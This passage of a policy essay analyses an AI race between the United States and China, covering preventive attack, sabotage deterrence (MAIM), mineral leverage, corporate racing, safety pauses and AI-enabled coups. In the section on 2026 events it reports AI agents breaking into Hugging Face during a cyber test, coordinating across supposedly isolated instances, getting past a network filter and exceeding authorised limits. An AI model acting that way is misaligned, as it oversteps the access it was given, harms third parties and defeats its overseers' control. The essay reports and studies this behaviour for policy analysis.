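Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. A company might stop publishing its models to earn more money, and a government might limit travel only to prevent foreign companies from recruiting its best researchers. Control of compute is the most useful signpost because an AGI project would need so many chips, but it can be misread. The State Council already wants a national computing network that gives businesses across the country access to chips, and building it would be a step towards wider adoption of AI. In a race, most of the network's chips would go to a single developer.

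## Whether other states would try to stop the leader

A government that has no plan to build superintelligence may still want to stop a rival from building it. The non-interference premise requires China to let the United States win, which the United States cannot assume even if China is not racing. States can also resist without sabotage or war, since rivals can withhold minerals or steal research, and allies can buy their AI elsewhere.

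### The motive to attack early

A preventive attack is one that a state launches because it expects its position to get worse. In the Perry World House collection on the AGI race, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller explains that an AI race would lead to such an attack only if a state's leaders had a motive, such as fear that a rival was about to become far more powerful, and decided that attacking was worth the risk.

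Katzke and Futerman argue that states that believe AI will give the leader decisive power would have a reason to attack, and would have to do so before the leader could disarm them. They cite a 1990 joint statement in which Washington and Moscow gave priority to nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, because such forces remove the incentive to strike first. An AI project that threatened those forces would restore that incentive. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which trailing countries regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The war game is weak evidence because players risk nothing by escalating.

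An attacker could erase the leader's advantage by delaying its programme, without destroying it. If the American lead is four to eight months, an attack that delayed American developers by eight months would be enough, provided that China's own work continued.

Whether an attack makes sense depends heavily on how much harm the attacker expects to suffer as a result. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20% chance that an American project will give Washington a decisive advantage, and believe an attack would halve that chance. The attack removes ten percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the harm they expect it to bring on China is less than a tenth of the harm they fear from a decisive American advantage. A missile strike on American soil would probably exceed that limit, because it could start a nuclear war. A covert operation that nobody could trace might bring far less harm. Mueller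 notes that strong defences do little to deter an attack that would bring the attacker little harm, because it can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed.

States other than China might also attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, which has nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems. The leader could also attack first. Mueller mentions that a state that already had AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its advantage.

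### How a leader might avoid an attack

Katzke and Futerman give three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war: its rivals do not understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or the race is close enough for rivals to think they can still win.

Rivals can't easily stay ignorant when American officials publicly promise military superiority. The paper dismisses their ignorance for a different reason, that the United States would then have no reason to race. But a government might want to finish before its rival noticed.

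A state could try to hide a project's existence or its progress. Hiding its existence is very hard. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite wartime security. Progress is easier to hide, because a data centre looks much the same from a satellite whether it is training a breakthrough model or answering customers' questions. A rival might therefore know about the project and fear it without knowing whether the danger was close.

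These three conditions are the only ways out if everyone believes that superintelligence brings decisive power. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument, presents China as having to choose between permanent subordination and military action. Mueller describes another possibility, in which China lets the United States reach AGI first, copies the results through espionage and expects to put them to better use. An attack would then be counterproductive, because it would disrupt the research China was copying. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

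Other states might also agree with James Fearon that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, in which case preventing an American lead would not be worth a war. Fearon argues that the United States would likewise have less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that China might reach AGI first. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. American claims of coming dominance could therefore provoke an attack even if AI never produced that dominance.

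### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed turning this danger into a form of deterrence, which their paper "Superintelligence Strategy" called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed about to give one state a monopoly on superintelligence. If every state expected its bid to fail, none would have much reason to make one. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predicted that such deterrence would become normal as governments understood the stakes.

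The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before its rival's project is complete rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The threatened actions would escalate if a rival ignored earlier warnings. States would begin by spying on each other's projects and stating which activities they would not accept. They could then covertly disrupt training and, at the extreme, physically damage AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss these steps in advance, so that a rival would take limited sabotage as a warning and not as the start of a war.

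### What the threat needs to work

**Visibility.** A state has to know when a rival is close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the proposal understates how hard this is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without the proposal. They recommend verifying where chips are located and using AI to help inspect data centres.

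Their reply is only partly convincing. A government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects has to act on its guesses, when it could otherwise wait. Inspections would help, but states that could agree on inspections might also be able to agree not to build superintelligence.

Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, expects speed to make companies and governments careless about security. Greater openness would help whichever of them is right, but a government in a race would be reluctant to provide it.

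The one trigger for sabotage that the proposal names is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human supervision. David Abecassis objects that such research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years.

The earlier example of an intelligence explosion supports them, since research took about a year and a half to become ten times as fast after full automation. But a rival that needed eight months to discover the automation would lose nearly half that time. Automation is also gradual, and a foreign government would struggle to tell whether AI was doing 90% of the research or all of it.

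Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a laboratory could cross a line in AI research without any outside sign, whereas everyone would notice if the grid went down.

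Analysts disagree about whether states have a workable means of stopping a rival's AI projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates a critique he wrote with two RAND colleagues, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier projects need large data centres that are hard to bury, most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

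Both claims can be true, because disrupting one project is much easier than disabling a country's whole AI industry. American frontier development is currently spread across several companies, which supports Mazarr's claim. Katzke and Futerman warn that the strict security needed to stop espionage would probably concentrate the work, making it more vulnerable to a single attack. A national project modelled on the Manhattan Project would therefore be easier to sabotage than the present industry.

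**Limited retaliation.** The state whose project is sabotaged must not respond with a major war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments recognise what superintelligence could do.

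Norms may well change, but the state under attack decides how to respond. A president who considered the American project defensive would not accept that argument. The Iranian comparison does not help much either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the MAIM proposal rests on the belief that the first state with superintelligence could use it to build still better AI and stronger cyber weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could reliably identify a saboteur or retaliate, and reply that MAIM needs neither, since sabotage stops the project even if nobody knows who did it. This is a fair answer on deterrence, but the victim of anonymous sabotage might blame the wrong country.

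### Whether the threat would deter anyone

A threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if everyone believes it. Rehman and colleagues point out that the state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. It may as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

Let *V* be the value of success to the racing state, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *K* any further harm it suffers, including wasted money. Racing is worth

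(1 − *s*)*V* − *sK*

and giving up is worth zero. If *K* is zero, racing is better unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, the further harm has to exceed a quarter of *V* to deter the racer. At 50%, it has to exceed all of *V*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. It could push that state away from the riskiest methods, such as fully autonomous research, and force it to spend on protection. If the state kept racing anyway, it would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are plausible, but they would slow a race without preventing it.

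Mazarr's most serious objection is that rivals would want to strike early, on weaker evidence, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block all later attacks. Each side would then watch the other with an intensity the RAND critique described as "verging on paranoia". Mazarr adds that MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first, whereas nuclear peace rested on the certainty of retaliation.

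The two sides disagree about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid fortifying them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a project stays vulnerable, rivals can wait, because they know they can still stop it later. Mazarr wants governments to disperse, hide and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody expects an attack to succeed, and to promise not to attack each other's projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put a more resilient AI industry ahead of winning the race.

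The disagreement is about how suddenly AI might change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would justify a war. If so, protection is reassuring. But if one project could produce a decisive advantage within months, a rival might attack before the protection was finished. Mueller adds that protection is expensive from the start and that an attacker can target whatever the defender has left exposed.

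Governments do not yet seem to share the fears behind MAIM. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they will stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest. These views make a preventive attack unlikely for now, but they are weak evidence of how either government would behave if it came to believe that the other was months from superintelligence.

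Data centres have already become military targets. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. Debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not attack it. These events show that cheap drones can reach very expensive facilities, and that a country hosting American data centres takes on some of the risk. They are not a case of deterrence by sabotage, because nothing suggests that Iran was trying to slow American AI development.

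### Minerals, espionage and diplomacy

China can pressure the United States without attacking it. Rhodium Group finds that China has a "chokehold" on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries. Factories need them for almost all electronics, from chips to finished devices, and especially for robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

China used this leverage in October 2025, when it announced broad new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. The exchange suggests that China can use minerals to win concessions on American export controls.

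Mineral limits would be less effective against a project near completion, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. They would matter more over several years, as the United States tried to build new data centres. They could also slow production of the drones, satellites and interceptors that might turn a lead in AI into military power.

Withholding critical inputs would also hurt China. Customers who fear a cut-off have a reason to find other suppliers, and Rhodium emphasises that China needs foreign markets to profit from its factories. It recommends that the United States and its partners build supply chains outside China and agree on a collective response if Beijing cuts off critical inputs.

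Espionage is cheaper than withholding minerals and helps China catch up instead of only holding the leader back. As long as espionage works, China also has less reason to attack.

Diplomacy works more slowly. China gains influence whenever other countries buy Chinese systems, so it does not have to persuade them to form an alliance against the United States. Rhodium describes a plan in which Chinese companies prove a technology at home, sell it abroad and then promote technical standards that favour their products. The most likely customers are developing countries that want to expand their manufacturing. The United States and its partners could respond by excluding Chinese equipment from their networks, which would leave Chinese factories with more capacity than they could use.

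### Whether friends would accept dependence

Allies have their own reasons to resist a dominant United States. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a country began fully autonomous AI research, even its allies would have reason to be alarmed, because a loss of control would threaten everyone.

In August 2026 Rhodium criticised American policies that "assume governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to US‑controlled technologies". The Fable 5 shutdown had already alarmed middle powers, states with considerable wealth or influence but no frontier AI industry to match America's or China's. Their governments saw that a decision made in the United States might also cut off their hospitals or armed forces.

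A defender of American dominance can reply that most countries gain more than they lose by depending on American AI. Clancy and Naugle describe the costs of AI sovereignty (a nation's degree of control over its own AI) as enormous, and expect that some nations may use their allies' AI instead. They compare this with buying foreign military aircraft, which gives a country a capable air force but leaves it reliant on the seller.

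One proposed measure of sovereignty is the computing power a country controls divided by all the computing power it uses. If a country with one unit of its own rents nine more, it has ten times as much computing power as before, but its sovereignty score falls from 100% to 10%. A government that mainly wants economic growth might gladly accept that trade-off.

Rhodium's findings support part of this reply, because they suggest that middle powers will struggle to build credible AI industries of their own. But its analysis also shows that the United States and its partners depend on each other. American AI relies on foreign chipmakers and equipment, and partners such as Japan, Australia and Taiwan can help fill American gaps in minerals, electrical equipment and devices. The United States also needs its allies to enforce chip controls.

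Middle powers' actions so far are closer to hedging than to defection. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, including very large computing centres. South Korea chose five teams that August to build national AI models, and in October Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. South Korea was reducing its dependence on foreign models while remaining dependent on American chips. The United Arab Emirates has gone further towards dependence by hosting large American data centres.

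Companies are hedging too. According to Rhodium, many now use American frontier models for their hardest tasks, cheap open-weight models for routine work, and their own computers for sensitive data.

Open-weight models also limit what the United States could gain by threatening to cut off a customer. The customer would have the trouble of switching to models about six months behind, which is a weak threat for most purposes but could matter in cyber defence. If the American lead widened to several years, the threat would be much stronger, and other governments would have more reason to fear it.

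The leader's aim affects how much resistance it meets. A country that only wants customers can guarantee that it will not withdraw access, but one that seeks dominance cannot sincerely do so, because the ability to withdraw access is part of the control it wants.

### Signposts

The thresholds are again judgements. Most of these signs would appear before a serious attempt to stop the leader, so watching for them is more useful than waiting for an attack.

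| Signpost | Reading that would weaken the premise | Reading that would strengthen it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared red lines | A nuclear power names an AI activity that it would use force to stop | The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects | Neither side seems to think in these terms (Mazarr) |
| Attacks on data centres | A state attacks one to slow a rival's AI development | Rivals leave AI facilities alone during a serious crisis | Iran hit two in the Emirates in March 2026, with no known aim of slowing AI (Clancy and Naugle) |
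| Critical minerals | China withholds them until Washington changes its AI policy | Suppliers outside China can meet American and allied needs | China keeps its chokehold and is ready to retaliate (Rhodium Group) |
| Allies' suppliers | Two close allies move important government systems from American models to others | Allies sign long contracts that guarantee access | Backlash after the Fable 5 shutdown, and growing interest in open-weight models (Rhodium Group) |

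Covert sabotage could happen without any of these signposts appearing. A sabotaged training run may look like an ordinary technical failure, and a company that discovered an attack might not want to disclose it. A government would need companies to report unexplained failures in confidence so that it could look for patterns across them.

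## Whether the leader could control its systems and its own power

Advocates of dominance often argue that a lead makes AI safer, because a country that is ahead can slow down when its systems become dangerous and still finish first, while a country level with its rival has to keep going. Aschenbrenner argued in "Situational Awareness" that a lead of one or two years would leave far more room for safety than a lead of one or two months.

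This argument supports only half of the control premise. Extra months may help the leader control its AI systems, but they do much less to help its institutions control the people who run those systems.

### A lead as time for safety

Holding back a dangerous system to make it safe uses up part of a country's lead. If the United States is six months ahead and holds a system back for four months, it has two months left. Most careful estimates put the lead at four to eight months, so the same delay could leave between zero and four months.

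Gaining dominance uses the same lead time as safety work. If the leader needs two months of exclusive use to turn its system into power over a rival, it can spend only four months of its six-month lead on safety, and if it needs all six, it has no time left for safety. Anyone who defends racing on the grounds of both safety and decisive power has to show that the lead is long enough for both.

One delay may not be enough either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares a developer's capability frontier (the most capable AI it has built) with its safety range (the most capable AI it could build safely). Development is safe only while the frontier stays within the range. Whenever the frontier is about to move outside it, the developer has to stop until safety research extends the range.

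Suppose AI can advance by one level a month, but safety research can extend the safe range by only 0.8 levels a month. A leader that stays within the safe range averages 0.8 levels a month. A rival that starts six levels behind and never pauses gains 0.2 levels a month on the leader and catches up after 30 months. If safety research extends the safe range by only 0.5 levels a month, the rival catches up after 12 months. A lead therefore gives the leader time to be careful, but not indefinitely if safety research is always slower than AI development.

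Much safety research is also less useful if a developer can't stop. Developers can learn about risks from tests for dangerous abilities, audits for hidden goals and forecasts of progress, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these warnings are of little use to a developer that will continue anyway. The ability to stop matters for methods of safely using AI that may not be trustworthy, because most researchers expect these methods to work only up to a certain level of capability.

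An advocate can reply that the leader could use its AI systems for safety research during the delay. If those systems could do the work of millions of researchers, four months might achieve as much as decades of human effort. This is the strongest argument for a short delay, but the leader would be relying on the same systems that might not be trustworthy. A close race would also tempt it to use them for other work. Katzke and Futerman expect competing states to move resources from control research to capabilities research.

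### Companies that race each other

The United States can use its lead to slow down only if its companies do so together. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, 17 models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

That count overstates how often the leading company changed, because a company can replace its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini and then its o1 held first place for a total of 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error.

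A better measure of how long a company can delay without losing its lead is the time its rivals take to match its best model. Epoch AI's scores give three examples from late 2025 and the first half of 2026.

| OpenAI model | Score and release date | First comparable model from another company | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7, 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) | 56 |
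| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9, 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (158.3) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3, 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (161.0) | 47 |

OpenAI's margin over Anthropic was therefore about seven to 12 weeks. It may have been shorter, because the index had no score for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If OpenAI had held back a model for four months while Anthropic continued, it would have ended up five to ten weeks behind. The United States would still have been ahead of China, but that would have done little to reassure OpenAI's investors.

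*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this problem mathematically, with each team deciding how much caution to give up for speed. In the model, adding teams can increase the risk of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Better information about rivals' progress also increases the risk. If the model is right, the public leaderboards that help governments track the national lead may make companies less careful.

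A law that made every American company stop at the same danger point would remove most of this problem. Each company could then delay without losing ground to its American rivals, and the delay could last up to the national lead of several months rather than a corporate lead of several weeks. The White House accord of September 2026 does not do this, because its commitments are voluntary.

The race with China has instead become an argument against such laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for a technological advantage that disappears within months.

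To show how quickly advantages disappear, Abiri cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps are a poor measure of a lead, but his argument also holds for a lag of four to eight months. His case that regulation often speeds up innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, and a requirement to stop training would slow a company down by design. A defender of regulation should accept that slowdown and argue that it is justified.

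### Leads and caution in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic explicitly linked caution to having a lead over competitors. Its earlier policy promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only under certain conditions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

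Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the company kept it in the version that took effect on 8 July. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary.

The change is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the change also makes the promise to pause weakest in a close race, when developers have the least time to notice and fix problems. With margins of seven to 12 weeks, a leading company might seldom judge its lead significant.

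A serious failure of control followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to the company's incident report. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

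Katzke and Futerman define loss of control as losing the ability to meaningfully constrain a system, even if it begins to act in unintended ways. The July attack was a temporary and partial loss of control, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them. But OpenAI did not identify them until nine days after the attack began, and a more capable system could do far more in that time.

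METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, so the attack is poor evidence that current AI systems seek power for its own sake. But it supports Katzke and Futerman's warning that even a harmless-looking goal can lead a system to act dangerously.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Within days OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that the filter incident triggered this pause, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites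 over the summer.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's rivals did not pause when it did in September. On 7 September GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on Artificial Analysis' index, with 53 points each. By 29 September Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The pause is unlikely to have caused this change, because Anthropic had probably done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before the pause began.

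These events count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI withheld a model when it was no longer in first place, and no treaty or law required it to. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, after its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Safety may not have been the only motive, because a company whose model ignores its limits could lose customers and face lawsuits.

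The pauses are weaker evidence that a lead would provide enough time for safety. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, about a thirteenth of a six-month national lead but more than a quarter of a seven-week corporate lead. No leading company is known to have stopped for four months. The pauses also came after systems had escaped their limits, while the budget argument depends on a developer recognising the danger and stopping beforehand.

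### Power at home

A state with AI powerful enough to dominate other states could also use it to dominate its own citizens, even if it had perfect technical control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and only one, a takeover by misaligned AI, is mainly a technical problem. The other four are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to AI systems.

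If each of the five has an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Completely solving the technical problem would lower that only to about 19%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a leader that has aligned its AI may still be in serious danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that reducing one risk can increase another, because AI that reliably obeys its owners is also more useful to owners who want to seize power.

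Katzke and Futerman direct this argument at those who want the United States to race in order to protect democracy. They agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. But they doubt that the United States would stay democratic if one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment controlled a superintelligence. The country's checks and balances would then depend on the goodwill of a few people.

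In their view, the race makes this outcome more likely. A racing state has to build the system quickly and secretly, so legislators and voters have little chance to influence how it works or who commands it. Passing laws takes time in a democracy, and AI cannot speed up public debate the way it might speed up research.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, describes how a takeover could happen. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check.

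The report describes three main dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to the leader rather than the law. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later relied on, so that they seemed trustworthy until a coup. A small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyber attack. A national project that kept its best systems secret to protect its lead would create this kind of exclusive access.

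The American record with nuclear weapons is weak evidence that the country's institutions could stop a president from using advanced AI to seize power. Nuclear weapons have given presidents enormous destructive power since 1945, and no president has used them to take over the country, but they are almost useless for governing a population. Sufficiently advanced AI might staff ministries, watch dissidents and police cities, none of which a president can do with nuclear weapons.

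The evidence for AI-enabled coups is still theoretical, since nobody has carried one out. But a government that waited for a clear example might by then have lost the ability to respond. The danger would be greatest with systems that could replace most of a government's workforce.

### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers and governments agree on rules for what AI may do and build those rules into the systems. They say military and government AI should obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Independent auditors should check systems for secret loyalties, and better security should stop insiders from adding them. Several groups should have access to the most powerful systems, so that none of them can gain a decisive advantage over the others.

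Katzke and Futerman similarly compare a superintelligence to soldiers, whom we want to refuse illegal orders. They argue that it would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions.

This safeguard conflicts with the usual idea of control, which is that an AI system should do what it is told. A system that always obeys is dangerous under a criminal president, but one that sometimes refuses could also be dangerous if it misjudges the law. If two officials each claimed to be the lawful commander during a disputed election, a military AI would have to obey one, obey neither or wait for a court, and each choice could decide who holds power. Developers would have to decide in advance how the AI should handle such cases, and the public would need to know what they had decided.

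An auditor who answers to the head of the project cannot protect the country from that person. Effective oversight would need people who have access to the systems and report to Congress, the courts or another independent body. But each additional person with access could leak secrets to a rival, so guarding against a coup makes the protection premise harder to satisfy.

### One national project or several

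Katzke and Futerman raise the possibility that no safeguard could make superintelligence compatible with democracy. If some could, their strength depends partly on how many organisations build the most powerful AI. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the work in a single national project. He argued that a military chain of command and constitutional checks were safer than leaving superintelligence to the head of a private company.

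A single project would end the race between American companies. It could use the whole national lead for safety work, with no risk that a domestic rival would release a similar model seven weeks later. The government could also protect it from spies far better than companies can protect themselves.

Hadshar and Davidson examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They were unsure whether centralisation would reduce racing or improve security. It would end competition within the West but might make China race harder, and a better-protected project would also be a more attractive target. They thought the clearest effect would be to concentrate power, and tentatively concluded that a single project would be a mistake.

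Competing companies provide checks that a single project would lack. If one company's systems behave suspiciously, another company's systems can help investigate them. Employees who object to a dangerous plan can resign and work for a competitor. A government that buys from several suppliers is less exposed to a secret loyalty in any one of them.

These checks work only while the companies stay close in capability. If one of them began an intelligence explosion and pulled far ahead, the others could no longer restrain it, and the country would have a single dominant project without any of the public oversight that a government project might have.

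| Arrangement | Time available for a safety delay | Main danger at home |
|---|---|---|
| Competing companies without binding rules | About seven to 12 weeks before a domestic rival catches up | One company pulls ahead with little oversight |
| Competing companies under a shared duty to pause | Most of the national lead | Government enforces the rules selectively against companies it dislikes |
| One national project | Most of the national lead | A few officials control the only frontier system |

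The second arrangement offers most of the safety benefit of a national project while keeping several centres of power. It would need regulators who could tell when a model had reached the danger point, which companies would have an incentive to hide. Advocates of a single project still have to explain why ending the domestic race requires merging the companies.

### The state or the companies

A national dominance strategy assumes that the state would hold the power, but private companies now build and run the frontier systems. OpenAI, for example, has chosen to limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. If such abilities ever gave decisive power, a company would be choosing who received it.

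The government has strong powers, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed, and it could probably take over a company's data centres in an emergency. But it would still need the engineers who understand the systems, and it could not easily tell whether the company's models contained secret loyalties. A state that depended on a single company for its military AI might therefore not fully control its own weapons.

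Voters have some control over a government and almost none over a company, which favours the state as long as elections still work. But combining the most powerful AI with the army and the police would end the separation of economic and military power that now limits both. A partnership between a dominant company and a president who protected it could be worse than either alone, because each would have a reason to shield the other from oversight.

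The answer also affects how much other countries should trust American promises. They might have little reason to rely on a treaty signed by the president if a company could ignore it, or on a company's promise to share its technology if the government could overrule it.

### Signposts

The thresholds in this table are judgements.

| Signpost | Reading that would weaken the premise | Reading that would strengthen it | Latest reading |
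|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to spend the lead | Leading companies stay within three months of each other, with no shared duty to pause | A law makes all of them stop at the same danger point | 47 to 84 days between OpenAI and Anthropic (Epoch AI) |
| Timing of pauses | A company passes its own danger point and cites competitors as the reason | A leading company stops for at least three months because of a test result, before any incident | Shorter pauses in August 2026, after an incident |
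| Detection of escaped agents | A developer takes more than two days to trace an attack to its own systems | Developers stop every escape within hours for a year | Nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack |
| Command of government AI | One person can change the instructions of military AI without a second approval | Independent auditors check for secret loyalties and report to Congress | Unknown |
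| Access to the best systems | One company or agency keeps a far better model to itself for over six months | Several independent bodies can use and test unreleased models | Voluntary commitments to outside audits |

Two of these measures, the time OpenAI took to trace the July attack and the gap between the leading companies, are already on the wrong side of their thresholds. Better monitoring could fix the tracing time within a year. Correcting the gap would probably require legislation, which the leading companies have little reason to ask for unless it also binds their competitors.

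## What earlier technology races show

Governments have tried to win or keep technological leads before, and historians can now compare what leaders believed about their rivals with what those rivals were doing. Five cases are most relevant to a dominance strategy: American races against rivals who were hardly competing, the American nuclear monopoly, Western controls on computer sales to the Soviet bloc, American controls on satellites, and the ban on biological weapons.

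### The German bomb programme

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39. American and British scientists, many of them refugees from Nazi Europe, assumed that their former colleagues would see its military use and might already be ahead. They had almost no intelligence about German work. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the atomic research in Chicago, judged German progress by American progress and warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could have atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States.

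German Army Ordnance had already decided that uranium research could not influence the outcome of the war and passed it to a civilian agency, according to Mark Walker, a historian of German science. The scientists then had to persuade officials that their work still mattered. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, argued that Germany should continue because the Americans were probably working on the same problem. Scientists in both countries were using a presumed rival to justify their research.

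Walker thinks the German and American nuclear programmes had achieved similar results by the summer of 1942. Reed (2025) disagrees in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book. By late 1941 British and American scientists had studied critical mass, explosive yield, triggering and much of the practical engineering, and Reed does not think the Germans understood these problems equally well. The Americans then built enormous factories, while the Germans never got a reactor working.

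Better evidence reached Washington slowly and changed little. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb programme, because its agents could easily trace Heisenberg's movements and saw no factories large enough for one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final until someone explained away reports of German uranium stocks.

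In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found documents that their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, called "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The first American test was still eight months away. Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory because the project's original purpose had gone, but his colleagues stayed, and the target became Japan.

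The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) judges that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems fair, since they were at war with Germany, where fission had been discovered. Groves wanted certainty that no German bomb existed. That standard is harder to defend as a general rule, because no intelligence service could meet it without access to Germany.

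Governments have better evidence about AI than Compton had about the German bomb project. They can test Chinese models, track chip imports and read official plans, and the United States and China are not at war. If a rival ran a secret project, officials would still be tempted to judge its progress as Compton did, from what they themselves would do.

### The missile gap

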